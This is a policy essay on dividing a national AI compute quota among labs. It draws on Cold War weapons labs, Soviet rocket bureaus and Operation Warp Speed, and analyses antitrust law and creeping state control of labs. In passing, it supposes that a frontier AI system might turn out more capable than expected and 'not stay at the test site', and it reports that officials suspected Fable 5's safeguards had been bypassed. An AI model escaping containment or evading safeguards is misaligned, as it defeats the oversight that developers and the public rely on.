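The main objection to a second weapons laboratory was that it would divide scarce people and material, and people now object to splitting a compute quota for the same reason. Few physicists knew how to design a bomb, and most of them worked at Los Alamos. Bomb material was limited too, and any that one laboratory used in a test was lost to the other. In December 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, rejected Edward Teller's proposal for a second laboratory. Gordon Dean, who chaired the commission, also opposed it.

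By the following summer Dean had agreed to a second laboratory, and historians disagree about why. In *The Second Weapons Lab* (Physics and History, 2020), Tom Ramos gives most of the credit to the Air Force. By his account, the Air Force tried to set up its own laboratory near Chicago, and its chief scientist arranged for Teller to brief the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. The Pentagon and the Secretary of State then pressed Dean until he gave in. Ramos admits that his account differs from most.

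*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) gives a more practical reason. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, California, where a team was building a giant accelerator meant to produce plutonium. His young colleagues had also just run a successful experiment during a nuclear test. Lawrence could therefore offer buildings and trained people without taking them from Los Alamos, which answered much of the objection about talent. Oppenheimer and Dean both testified later that this helped change their minds. Pressure from the Air Force probably forced the commission to act, and Lawrence's offer led it to choose Livermore.

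### Livermore's failures and successes

The new laboratory at Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Dean thought it was impossible to write a specific charter for the laboratory. His concerns became an unwritten rule that Livermore should not compete with Los Alamos for staff or scarce material, or duplicate its designs.

Livermore's early tests went badly. The first two, in the spring of 1953, each yielded about 0.2 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025). After these failures, Bradbury asked "Where are the new ideas?", according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020). In April 1954 Livermore's first hydrogen device, tested in the Pacific, yielded about 110 kilotons, roughly a tenth of what its designers had predicted. Teller recalled in *The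 Pre-mortem and Post-mortem committees* that a colleague studied this misfire and found that the next, more expensive shot could not succeed either.

The commission kept funding Livermore, which by 1954 had well over a thousand staff and a budget that had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its first successful test, in March 1955, yielded about 7 kilotons. Until then, it had used people, money, test time and bomb material for two and a half years without producing a working weapon. An official who allocated compute by results would probably have closed it in 1954. The National Academies report takes the failures as a sign that the designers were trying something new. That may be right, but a quota committee would find it hard to accept at the time.

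Livermore then found its speciality in compact warheads. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that it could build a one-megaton warhead for a submarine missile within five years. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the warhead would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any existing weapon of that power. The Navy gave Livermore the job in 1957 and received the first warheads in 1960. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) reports that by the end of the decade most warheads in the American strategic stockpile were Livermore designs. It appeared in Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, but Los Alamos also concedes that Teller's boast "proved justified".

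Competition between Los Alamos and Livermore probably did little to speed up the first hydrogen bomb, although Washington Monthly reports that historians think it gave America the bomb sooner. Los Alamos tested the first one on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, and also built the first versions that an aircraft could carry. The threat of a rival may have pushed Los Alamos a little, but Livermore had 123 people and no designs of its own, so it can hardly have done more. The case for competition rests on the later, smaller warheads.

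The unwritten rule against duplication may have made the second laboratory useful, because Livermore's designers had to explore ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. The MIT thesis *Warhead politics* lists this rule among the forces that shaped the laboratories' strategies, along with military demand and congressional support for competition. A government dividing a compute quota could copy the rule by giving a second lab its share only if it worked on something different. The government would then need officials who could tell a new approach from a relabelled old one.

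The objection about scarce material also weakened because the supply grew. Prospectors found large uranium deposits on the Colorado plateau, and the government built new reactors in South Carolina to make plutonium. By the time Livermore became a serious competitor, both laboratories could have more material. A compute cap would prevent that kind of growth, so the second lab's share would keep coming out of the first lab's.

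### Reviewing each other's designs

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and the National Academies committee strongly endorsed the practice. The committee relied on its members' experience and on discussions with laboratory experts, who had reason to favor a system that had employed them. The competitions also produced more kinds of warhead, which pleased the armed forces but would be a drawback of rivalry if a quota were meant to slow down dangerous technology.

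For most of this period the laboratories checked each other's work only occasionally, especially after failed tests. In the best-known case, Livermore developed and began testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Teller and others promoted the laser in the 1980s as a missile defence, but Los Alamos scientists showed that the concept was infeasible. A single laboratory might have found the flaw itself, but its managers would have had less reason to look.

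When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, designers lost their most reliable way to settle arguments, and the laboratories reviewed each other's work more intensively, according to the National Academies. A rival's review can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and advised against building it because it thought the design unsafe. According to Washington Monthly, this judgement was mistaken and Los Alamos was insulted by it. A competitor's review is therefore useful evidence, but someone else has to decide who is right.

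### The Soviet second centre

The Soviet Union opened a second bomb design centre in 1955, three years after the United States did. Soviet designers had worked since 1946 at a secret centre in Sarov, east of Moscow. The new one, now called Snezhinsk, was in the Urals. Historians usually say officials wanted competition, with Livermore as an example, and a reserve centre farther from the western border in case of war.

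Much of the new centre's core staff came from Sarov, so the Soviets split their scarce talent, which Lawrence had mostly avoided doing. The split doesn't seem to have done much harm. By its own account, the new centre designed the first hydrogen warhead to enter Soviet service and tested it in 1957.

The duplication that critics of a second American laboratory had feared did happen in the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer at Sarov, described two similar high-yield bombs that the two Soviet centres had ready for testing in 1962. He thought one test was enough and that fallout from the other would kill people for nothing. He appealed to the minister in charge and then to Khrushchev, but the second test went ahead. One ministry ran both centres and could have cancelled it. Putting two labs under one authority doesn't prevent waste if that authority is unwilling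 to refuse either of them.

### Rival rocket bureaus

The Soviet Moon programme is the best warning against dividing a limited budget. In August 1964, three years after President Kennedy set the goal of an American landing, the Soviet government approved two crewed lunar projects. Sergei Korolev's design bureau was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and Vladimir Chelomei's was to send one around it without landing. Each bureau had its own large rocket, and the two competed for money and political favour. Chelomei, who had hired Khrushchev's son, lost influence when Khrushchev was removed from power that October.

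The split also divided the suppliers. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, disagreed with Korolev about fuel and refused to build the engines he wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines, and used 30 of his engines in the first stage of the N1 rocket. To save time and money, Korolev's engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before launch. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972. One destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The government ended the programme in 1974.

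NASA also used competition, but it picked one option at the end of each contest. Companies bid for contracts, and in 1962 the agency settled on one way to land on the Moon. The Soviets spent far less than the roughly $25 billion that Apollo cost. They also started late, and Korolev died in January 1966, so nobody can say how much of their failure came from the rivalry between their design bureaus. That rivalry did produce Chelomei's Proton rocket, which was still launching satellites half a century later.

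The Soviet leadership had a fixed pool of resources and wouldn't make a final choice between competing groups, so each got too little. The same could easily happen with compute. If a breakthrough needs a very large run, a ministry that gives five labs equal shares to keep them content may leave none of them with enough compute to do it.

### Several vaccine makers, one funder

Operation Warp Speed went much better. In May 2020 the US government set out to get a Covid vaccine within months, though vaccines normally take years. It backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies, and committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. It paid for large trials and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Officials also used priority orders to get scarce supplies to the chosen companies ahead of other customers.

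American regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine or the one from Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, who got the dose wrong in an early trial. A planner who picked one of these six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of a usable vaccine by the end of 2020 and a one-in-three chance of never getting one. Pfizer and Moderna both used messenger RNA, which had never before produced an approved vaccine, so a cautious planner might well have chosen something else.

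Some features of the programme made rivalry work. The government could raise its spending as it went. All six companies aimed at the same known target, and the trials used similar measures, so officials could compare the results. The Food and Drug Administration, which had not developed any of the vaccines, decided which ones the public could use. If a candidate failed, few people outside its trials received it. Supporters of a Warp Speed for AI, such as Laye, would need to say who would act as regulator, because no agency has an accepted test for whether a frontier model is safe.

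### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Atomic Energy Commission owned both American weapons laboratories and paid the same university to manage them. The laboratories competed hard, but they had no shareholders, and when a test failed they shared the results to find the flaw. Private AI labs have investors and trade secrets, and they poach one another's staff. A government that handed out compute could require labs to share results from failed tests in return, though a lab might then report fewer failures.

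The weapons laboratories' only customers were also the armed forces. A frontier lab uses about half its compute to serve paying customers, whose money funds its research. Taking away its quota would therefore disrupt its business as well as its research, and its customers would complain. Warp Speed is the closest precedent in this respect, because it worked through companies that expected to sell their product. Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion purchase order but took no federal money to develop its vaccine, because it could pay for that itself.

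The American government could afford rival bomb designers and rival vaccine makers, but rival frontier labs would be much harder to fund. The chips that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025 would cost more than $50 billion, at about $1 billion per 32,000 H100s, while the whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $34 billion in 2025 prices. A state that wanted a second lab could hardly build one from its research budget, the way the Atomic Energy Commission built Livermore. But it wouldn't need to, because under a quota its power would come from deciding who may use compute, much as the commission's came from controlling bomb material.

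The largest difference is in which failures are dangerous. Livermore could tolerate its failures because the explosions were too small, but an unexpectedly large explosion was dangerous. On 1 March 1954, five weeks before Livermore's misfire in the same series of Pacific tests, a Los Alamos device called Bravo exploded with about 15 megatons, two and a half times the predicted yield. Its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

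The worst failure in AI development would look more like the Bravo test. A system would turn out far more capable than its developers expected, and it might not stay at the test site. America had two weapons laboratories at the time of Bravo, and that didn't prevent the mistake. A rival can catch such an error only if its experts see the design beforehand and don't share the same wrong assumption. The weapons laboratories mostly looked at each other's work after something had gone wrong, so a government that divided a compute quota partly for safety would have to require reviews before large training runs.

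## Would antitrust law let labs merge or share a quota?

In the United States, a merger of frontier labs would have to satisfy section 7 of the Clayton Act, and an agreement among separate labs on how much compute each may use would have to satisfy section 1 of the Sherman Act. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of deal between AI labs, so lawyers argue from older cases about oil companies and engineers.

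### Mergers

Section 7 forbids one company to buy another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government can sue before a merger has done any harm. Companies planning a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to ask a court to block the deal.

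Officials often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Under guidelines from 2023, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. Epoch AI's estimates of five developers' compute at the end of 2025 can stand in for market shares:

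| Merger | Index before | Index after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's lab and SpaceXAI | 2,220 | 2,540 | 320 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2,220 | 3,310 | 1,100 |
| All five | 2,220 | 10,000 | 7,780 |

Even a merger of the two smallest would exceed both thresholds. A real case would probably count sales instead of chips and include more developers, which would lower the figures, but a merger of all five seems unlikely to be allowed under any definition of the market.

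The companies could try to rebut the presumption. Merging firms often argue that newcomers will keep prices down, but under a quota a newcomer couldn't get compute. The companies might also cite the savings from no longer repeating each other's experiments. Courts are sceptical of such savings and want proof that only the merger could produce them and that customers would benefit.

An administration that wants a merger can decline to fight it. In 2006 the FTC let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket businesses in the United Launch Alliance, which left the government with one company to launch its larger satellites. The Defense Department had said the benefits to national security outweighed the loss of competition, and the FTC imposed only conditions on how the venture treated other companies. SpaceX ended the monopoly about nine years later.

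States can bring their own antitrust cases even after federal approval. After the Justice Department settled a monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation in 2026, a group of states kept litigating and won a jury verdict in April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. A merger arranged by the White House could therefore well be challenged in court.

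If the government itself bought the labs, antitrust law would probably not apply. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, wasn't subject to antitrust law.

### Agreements to divide the compute

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight lists these as price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and restrictions on output. Victims can sue for three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes.

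Suppose four labs agree that each will use at most 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. If no law caps the national total, they have agreed to produce less, much as an oil cartel does when it gives each member a quota. If a law already caps the total at 10^28, they can argue that their agreement doesn't reduce it. But they have promised not to compete for one another's shares, which looks like dividing a market.

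The labs would probably say they did it for safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a legal researcher, explains why a court might reject that defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that this would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry couldn't decide otherwise for itself.

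Felstead concedes that judges might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. Even so, a lab that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation.

Antitrust officials have also challenged agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled the same year. Their delay kept dirty cars on the road, whereas an AI pause would aim to prevent harm, but both involve rivals agreeing not to outdo one another.

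### Sharing information, slowing down and merging

People who argue about an "AI antitrust exemption" often have different kinds of cooperation in mind, and the law treats them very differently.

| What the labs do | How a court would probably treat it | Legal objection | What could protect the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks, faults and safety tests | Rule of reason | Weak | Guidance from the agencies |
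| Agree to slow down or limit training | Possibly illegal per se | Strong | A new statute, perhaps section 708 |
| Agree among themselves who gets which share of the quota | Probably illegal per se | Very strong | A law that sets the shares |
| Merge | Section 7, with a presumption of harm | Strong, if anyone sues | A settlement or a special statute |

There is a good precedent for letting labs share warnings about a model's faults. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from exchanging technical details of cyber threats, which is a similar kind of information. According to commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, such exchanges shouldn't extend to release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation.

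Labs are wary even of the safe kind of collaboration. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes this wariness at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The group's director testified that, because of antitrust worries, members had talked only cautiously about how to spot distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, and not at all about how to counter it. The article's writers advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the problem being serious, but the account is plausible because lawyers are paid to avoid risk.

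Felstead shows how the antitrust risk grows when labs try to slow down together. He considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If every lab decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but rivals may carry on. If the labs sign a contract with each other, they risk per se treatment. They would be safer if each signed separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses, though one lab's failure would still stop another's work. Verification and penalties make a pause credible but are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

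### Four possible shelters

**Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government of their venture pay ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Labs that pooled part of the quota for one joint training run might qualify. But the Act's definition of a joint venture mostly excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it wouldn't cover a promise to slow down or to stay within a share.

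**Business review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Just Security says that answers often take months, though during the Covid pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within a week. A favourable letter doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. Companies also have less general guidance since the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May.

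Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors when it finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. Shipping companies have long had such agreements to provide tankers and cargo ships in wartime, and the government used another in 2020 for scarce medical supplies.

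Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act, but the expiry clause leaves out section 708, which stays in force even when other parts lapse. It is more doubtful whether section 708 would cover a quota agreement. The shipping and medical agreements helped the government get more of something it needed, and an agreement to train fewer or smaller models would do the opposite. The government could argue that uncontrolled AI threatens national defence, but it would have to believe this itself, and any lab could refuse to join.

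Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Companies could share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit AI training, as long as they first told the Justice Department in writing. They wouldn't need its approval. If sued, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk.

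The bill would forbid companies to use information sharing to divide markets, but the text doesn't apply that ban to agreed limits on training. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists market allocation as conduct that "stays illegal", without distinguishing it from such limits. Labs could probably use the bill to agree that each would train less. An agreement that gave one lab 40 percent of the quota and another 10 percent would be harder to defend, because the shares would decide which lab earned the most, and the labs would have to prove that this had played almost no part in their agreement. The exemption doesn't mention mergers.

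An earlier version gave regulators more power. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), part of the annual defence bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have gone to court if it found them "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, only the attorney general could seek to stop companies that had met their burden of proof, and only by showing that their agreement would probably increase the security risks.

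### The dispute of autumn 2026

Most of the public argument followed Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Besides inviting evaluators into the labs, he wanted frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits, which he wanted governments to extend worldwide later. According to Holland & Knight, the limits might cover training compute. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day.

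Objections followed within days. On 14 September Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that existing law covered dangerous products and that there was "no AI exemption" from it. Her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, also objected. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, and he thought the companies wanted regulation and an exemption as barriers against new competitors.

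That same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was in Washington to meet lawmakers. He said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the talks seemed to be about safety rather than a broad slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei were not necessarily disagreeing.

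Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, took a softer line on 17 September. He said any worried frontier lab would get a meeting, but none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance. Two days later Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job under Biden, argued that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that the law already permits genuine safety work.

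By 7 October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Khan and Kanter are more persuasive on sharing safety information, since the legal risk there is small and clear guidance could reduce it further. Their point doesn't answer Amodei's request, because competitors who agree to slow down face a serious legal risk. Kanter's view that firms needn't coordinate is also open to doubt, because in the racing models described earlier, a lab that slows down alone usually loses ground to its rivals. Updating the 2014 guidance wouldn't settle the matter, because it deals with technical information and not with how much companies produce.

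Antitrust specialists have mostly sided with the sceptics. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slowdown. Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, in which case guidance alone couldn't make a slowdown legal.

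The bill's fate is unclear. Bloomberg reported in September that negotiators had folded it into the defence bill, while Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, and there seem to be no reports that an exemption has been enacted. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). He might accept an exemption more readily than a mandate.

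### When the government sets the shares

Most of the section 1 problem goes away if Congress sets the quota and an agency allots it. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal order to stop aren't conspiring, and the same should hold for labs obeying a legal limit on their compute. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid a California programme restricting how many raisins growers could sell. The growers had proposed the programme and voted for it, but state officials had adopted and enforced it. Congress has even more freedom, because it can override the Sherman Act with a later law.

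Informal government approval doesn't protect companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. A division of compute under something like the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September would have the same weakness.

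Labs with official shares of the quota would still have to compete using the compute they had. They couldn't agree on prices or on which markets each would serve. If the law allowed labs to sell their quota shares, a lab that bought a rival's share would be acquiring an asset, and section 7 of the Clayton Act would apply unless Congress said otherwise.

A single project, by contrast, would require combining the companies. Congress could authorise a particular merger, as it did in 1966 for the two rival professional American football leagues. Such a law would protect the labs from federal antitrust suits and could block state ones too. Antitrust law is therefore a much greater obstacle to a merger that companies arrange themselves than to one that Congress wants.

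### Who would write the rules?

Antitrust law does little to stop labs from persuading the government to write a quota in their favour. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that companies may lobby together for a law even if their aim is to hurt competitors. Leading labs could therefore ask for shares based on past use. A newcomer would then get nothing, and by Epoch AI's estimates OpenAI would get 28 percent of the compute of the five largest developers and SpaceXAI 10 percent.

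Ferguson's worry about combining regulation with an exemption seems well founded. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology firms fear a waiver would strengthen the largest labs. Google, however, praised the Schiff–Banks bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The bill would keep labs' notices to the Justice Department secret, so a company shut out by their agreement might not learn of it. aicentral adds that a lab that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether its competitors can pass it. The labs' ownership is a further complication, since Microsoft holds about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

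Some critics go further and question the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to drug companies designing the approval process for their generic rivals. The request alone can't settle either accusation, because a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe and one that wanted to keep out competitors might ask for the same exemption. A real slowdown would also reduce the leading labs' sales. A better test is whether those labs would accept shares that an independent agency set in public, including some for newcomers.

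### European law

European Union law reaches many of the same results under different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes an agreed pause well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not find that they had fixed prices.

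Unlike American per se rules, Article 101 in principle lets companies defend any agreement. They must show that it improves production or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. Four labs that slowed down together might argue that safer AI counts as progress, but a single project would fail the last condition.

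An EU member state can't simply order companies to form a cartel. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Italian law that had match manufacturers divide production through a consortium. It held that Italy's competition authority had to set the law aside, but couldn't punish the firms for what the law had required of them before that decision. An EU government that let its labs divide a compute quota by committee could face the same objection, so an EU-wide law would be safer.

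The EU also reviews mergers between foreign companies that sell enough in Europe, and it can block one that would "significantly impede effective competition". In 2001 it stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although American officials had cleared the deal. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore get US approval to merge and still need EU approval, unless they gave up their European customers.

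## Would a quota push the state toward taking over the labs?

Hard nationalization means that the state takes ownership or direct command of a lab. Soft nationalization means that the state gradually gains control through contracts, rules and legal orders, while the shareholders keep the company. The term "soft nationalization" entered the AI debate in 2024 as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast of one merged project. Its proponents argued that a merger is unlikely because American politicians prefer private competition and because the leading labs are too valuable, and too closely tied to companies such as Google, for Washington to buy. They also argued that officials mostly want a say over uses that affect national security, which they can get through less drastic measures. Sceptics replied that officials who were truly frightened of superintelligence would find a way round the legal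 and financial obstacles.

The 2024 list of levers included control over how labs get compute, and a national quota would give the state the strongest form of that control.

### From reporting to ownership

The Cairo Review expects Washington to move through stages, with a takeover possible only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis breaks out:

| Stage | What the state does | American example | Would a quota require it? |
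|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Makes labs report training runs, tests and incidents | Reporting rules of 2023 | Yes, because someone has to count the operations |
| Conditional permission | Decides which runs or releases may go ahead, and who may use a model | Restriction on Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, for runs that exceed a lab's share |
| Operational integration | Directs computing capacity and works with labs on secret projects | Pentagon use of models in classified systems | In part: the allocation, not the secret work |
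| Hard nationalization | Owns or commands the lab | None | No |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose the reporting rules (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the labs' testing arrangements with the government have since been voluntary.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond:

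- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for instance by finding unknown software flaws or carrying out long research projects alone.
- Regulators learn too late about a large training run or a jump in capability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
- China makes a breakthrough, or someone finds a major loophole in the form of offshore compute.

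Directing computing capacity belongs to the third stage, so a quota would put a country in that stage as soon as officials allocated the first shares, even if none of these events had happened. The quota would make the second event less likely, because inspectors would be counting each lab's computing operations. The other three could still happen, and if any did, the government would already have much more power over the labs than it has today.

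### Control through the allotment

In the earlier example of four equal labs, each spends half its share of the quota on customers and half on research. If a ministry halves one lab's share, the lab can keep serving all its customers only by stopping all its research. The ministry can do this without taking control of the lab's chips, board or stock. It may never have to make the cut, because a lab that knows the cut is possible will probably give in first.

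Other ways of putting pressure on a lab are slower or weaker than cutting its quota. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at such a lab, lists six: moving chips and power, moving data and model weights, money, control of the board, pressure on researchers' visas, and selective regulation. jhallard estimates that redirecting chip orders takes months or years, and that handing an existing data centre to another lab takes weeks. A quota cut could take effect at once, though another lab would need idle chips to use the freed quota.

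Officials may be tempted to use such power for unrelated ends. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. The Washington Post then reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the board to reinstate him. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. But an official quoted in *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* (Tom's Hardware) said the Pentagon could have used it to shift more of Nvidia's production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. The board reinstated Huang after 11 days, during which Trump lobbied it directly.

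Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official said the conversations never happened. It also cites a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said the directors had not seen the discussions as a threat. This is thin evidence of what the government did, but the reported plan shows how control over a company's production could become control over who runs it.

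Dividing the quota gives officials more power over the labs the more freely they can change the shares. If a law fixed each lab's share for five years, a lab could defy a minister during that time, but few would risk it if the ministry reviewed the shares every quarter.

### What Washington did in 2026

The year's biggest dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans from military use of its Claude models. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms. Grantham-Philips (2026) notes in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had repeatedly voiced concern about unchecked government use of AI.

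In the end the government moved to stop using Anthropic's technology rather than force the company to supply it. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using it, and Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, trace the lawsuits that followed. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations in March. In August the judge struck down that designation and the order to contractors for good, because the Pentagon had violated administrative law and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

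Anthropic could afford to refuse because its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company put its yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, at $14 billion that month. By May it put the figure at more than $47 billion. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Under a quota, the government could have threatened the compute Anthropic needed to earn that revenue. A lab that lost compute for political reasons could sue, as Anthropic did, and the first ruling in Anthropic's case came only 17 days after it sued. But a judge would find it harder to identify retaliation if officials said they had judged another lab's research more useful.

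In June the government acted faster and explained less. Anthropic released two models on 9 June: Mythos 5 for selected security organisations and Fable 5 for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards but gave Anthropic no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted the officials.

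Ten days before the restriction, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and rejected any system of licences for frontier models. His government then used an export law to take two AI models off the market. This is the best evidence from 2026 that officials will use whatever powers they have in an emergency, and a quota would give them a stronger one.

Talk of public ownership also grew that summer. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). It already had a stake in the chip maker Intel. Under one plan, OpenAI would have donated shares to a public fund, while Anthropic stayed out. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a report that Sam Altman had suggested leading AI companies give 5 percent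 each. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*, reports Bloomberg's view that Trump's plan would make "George Orwell blush".

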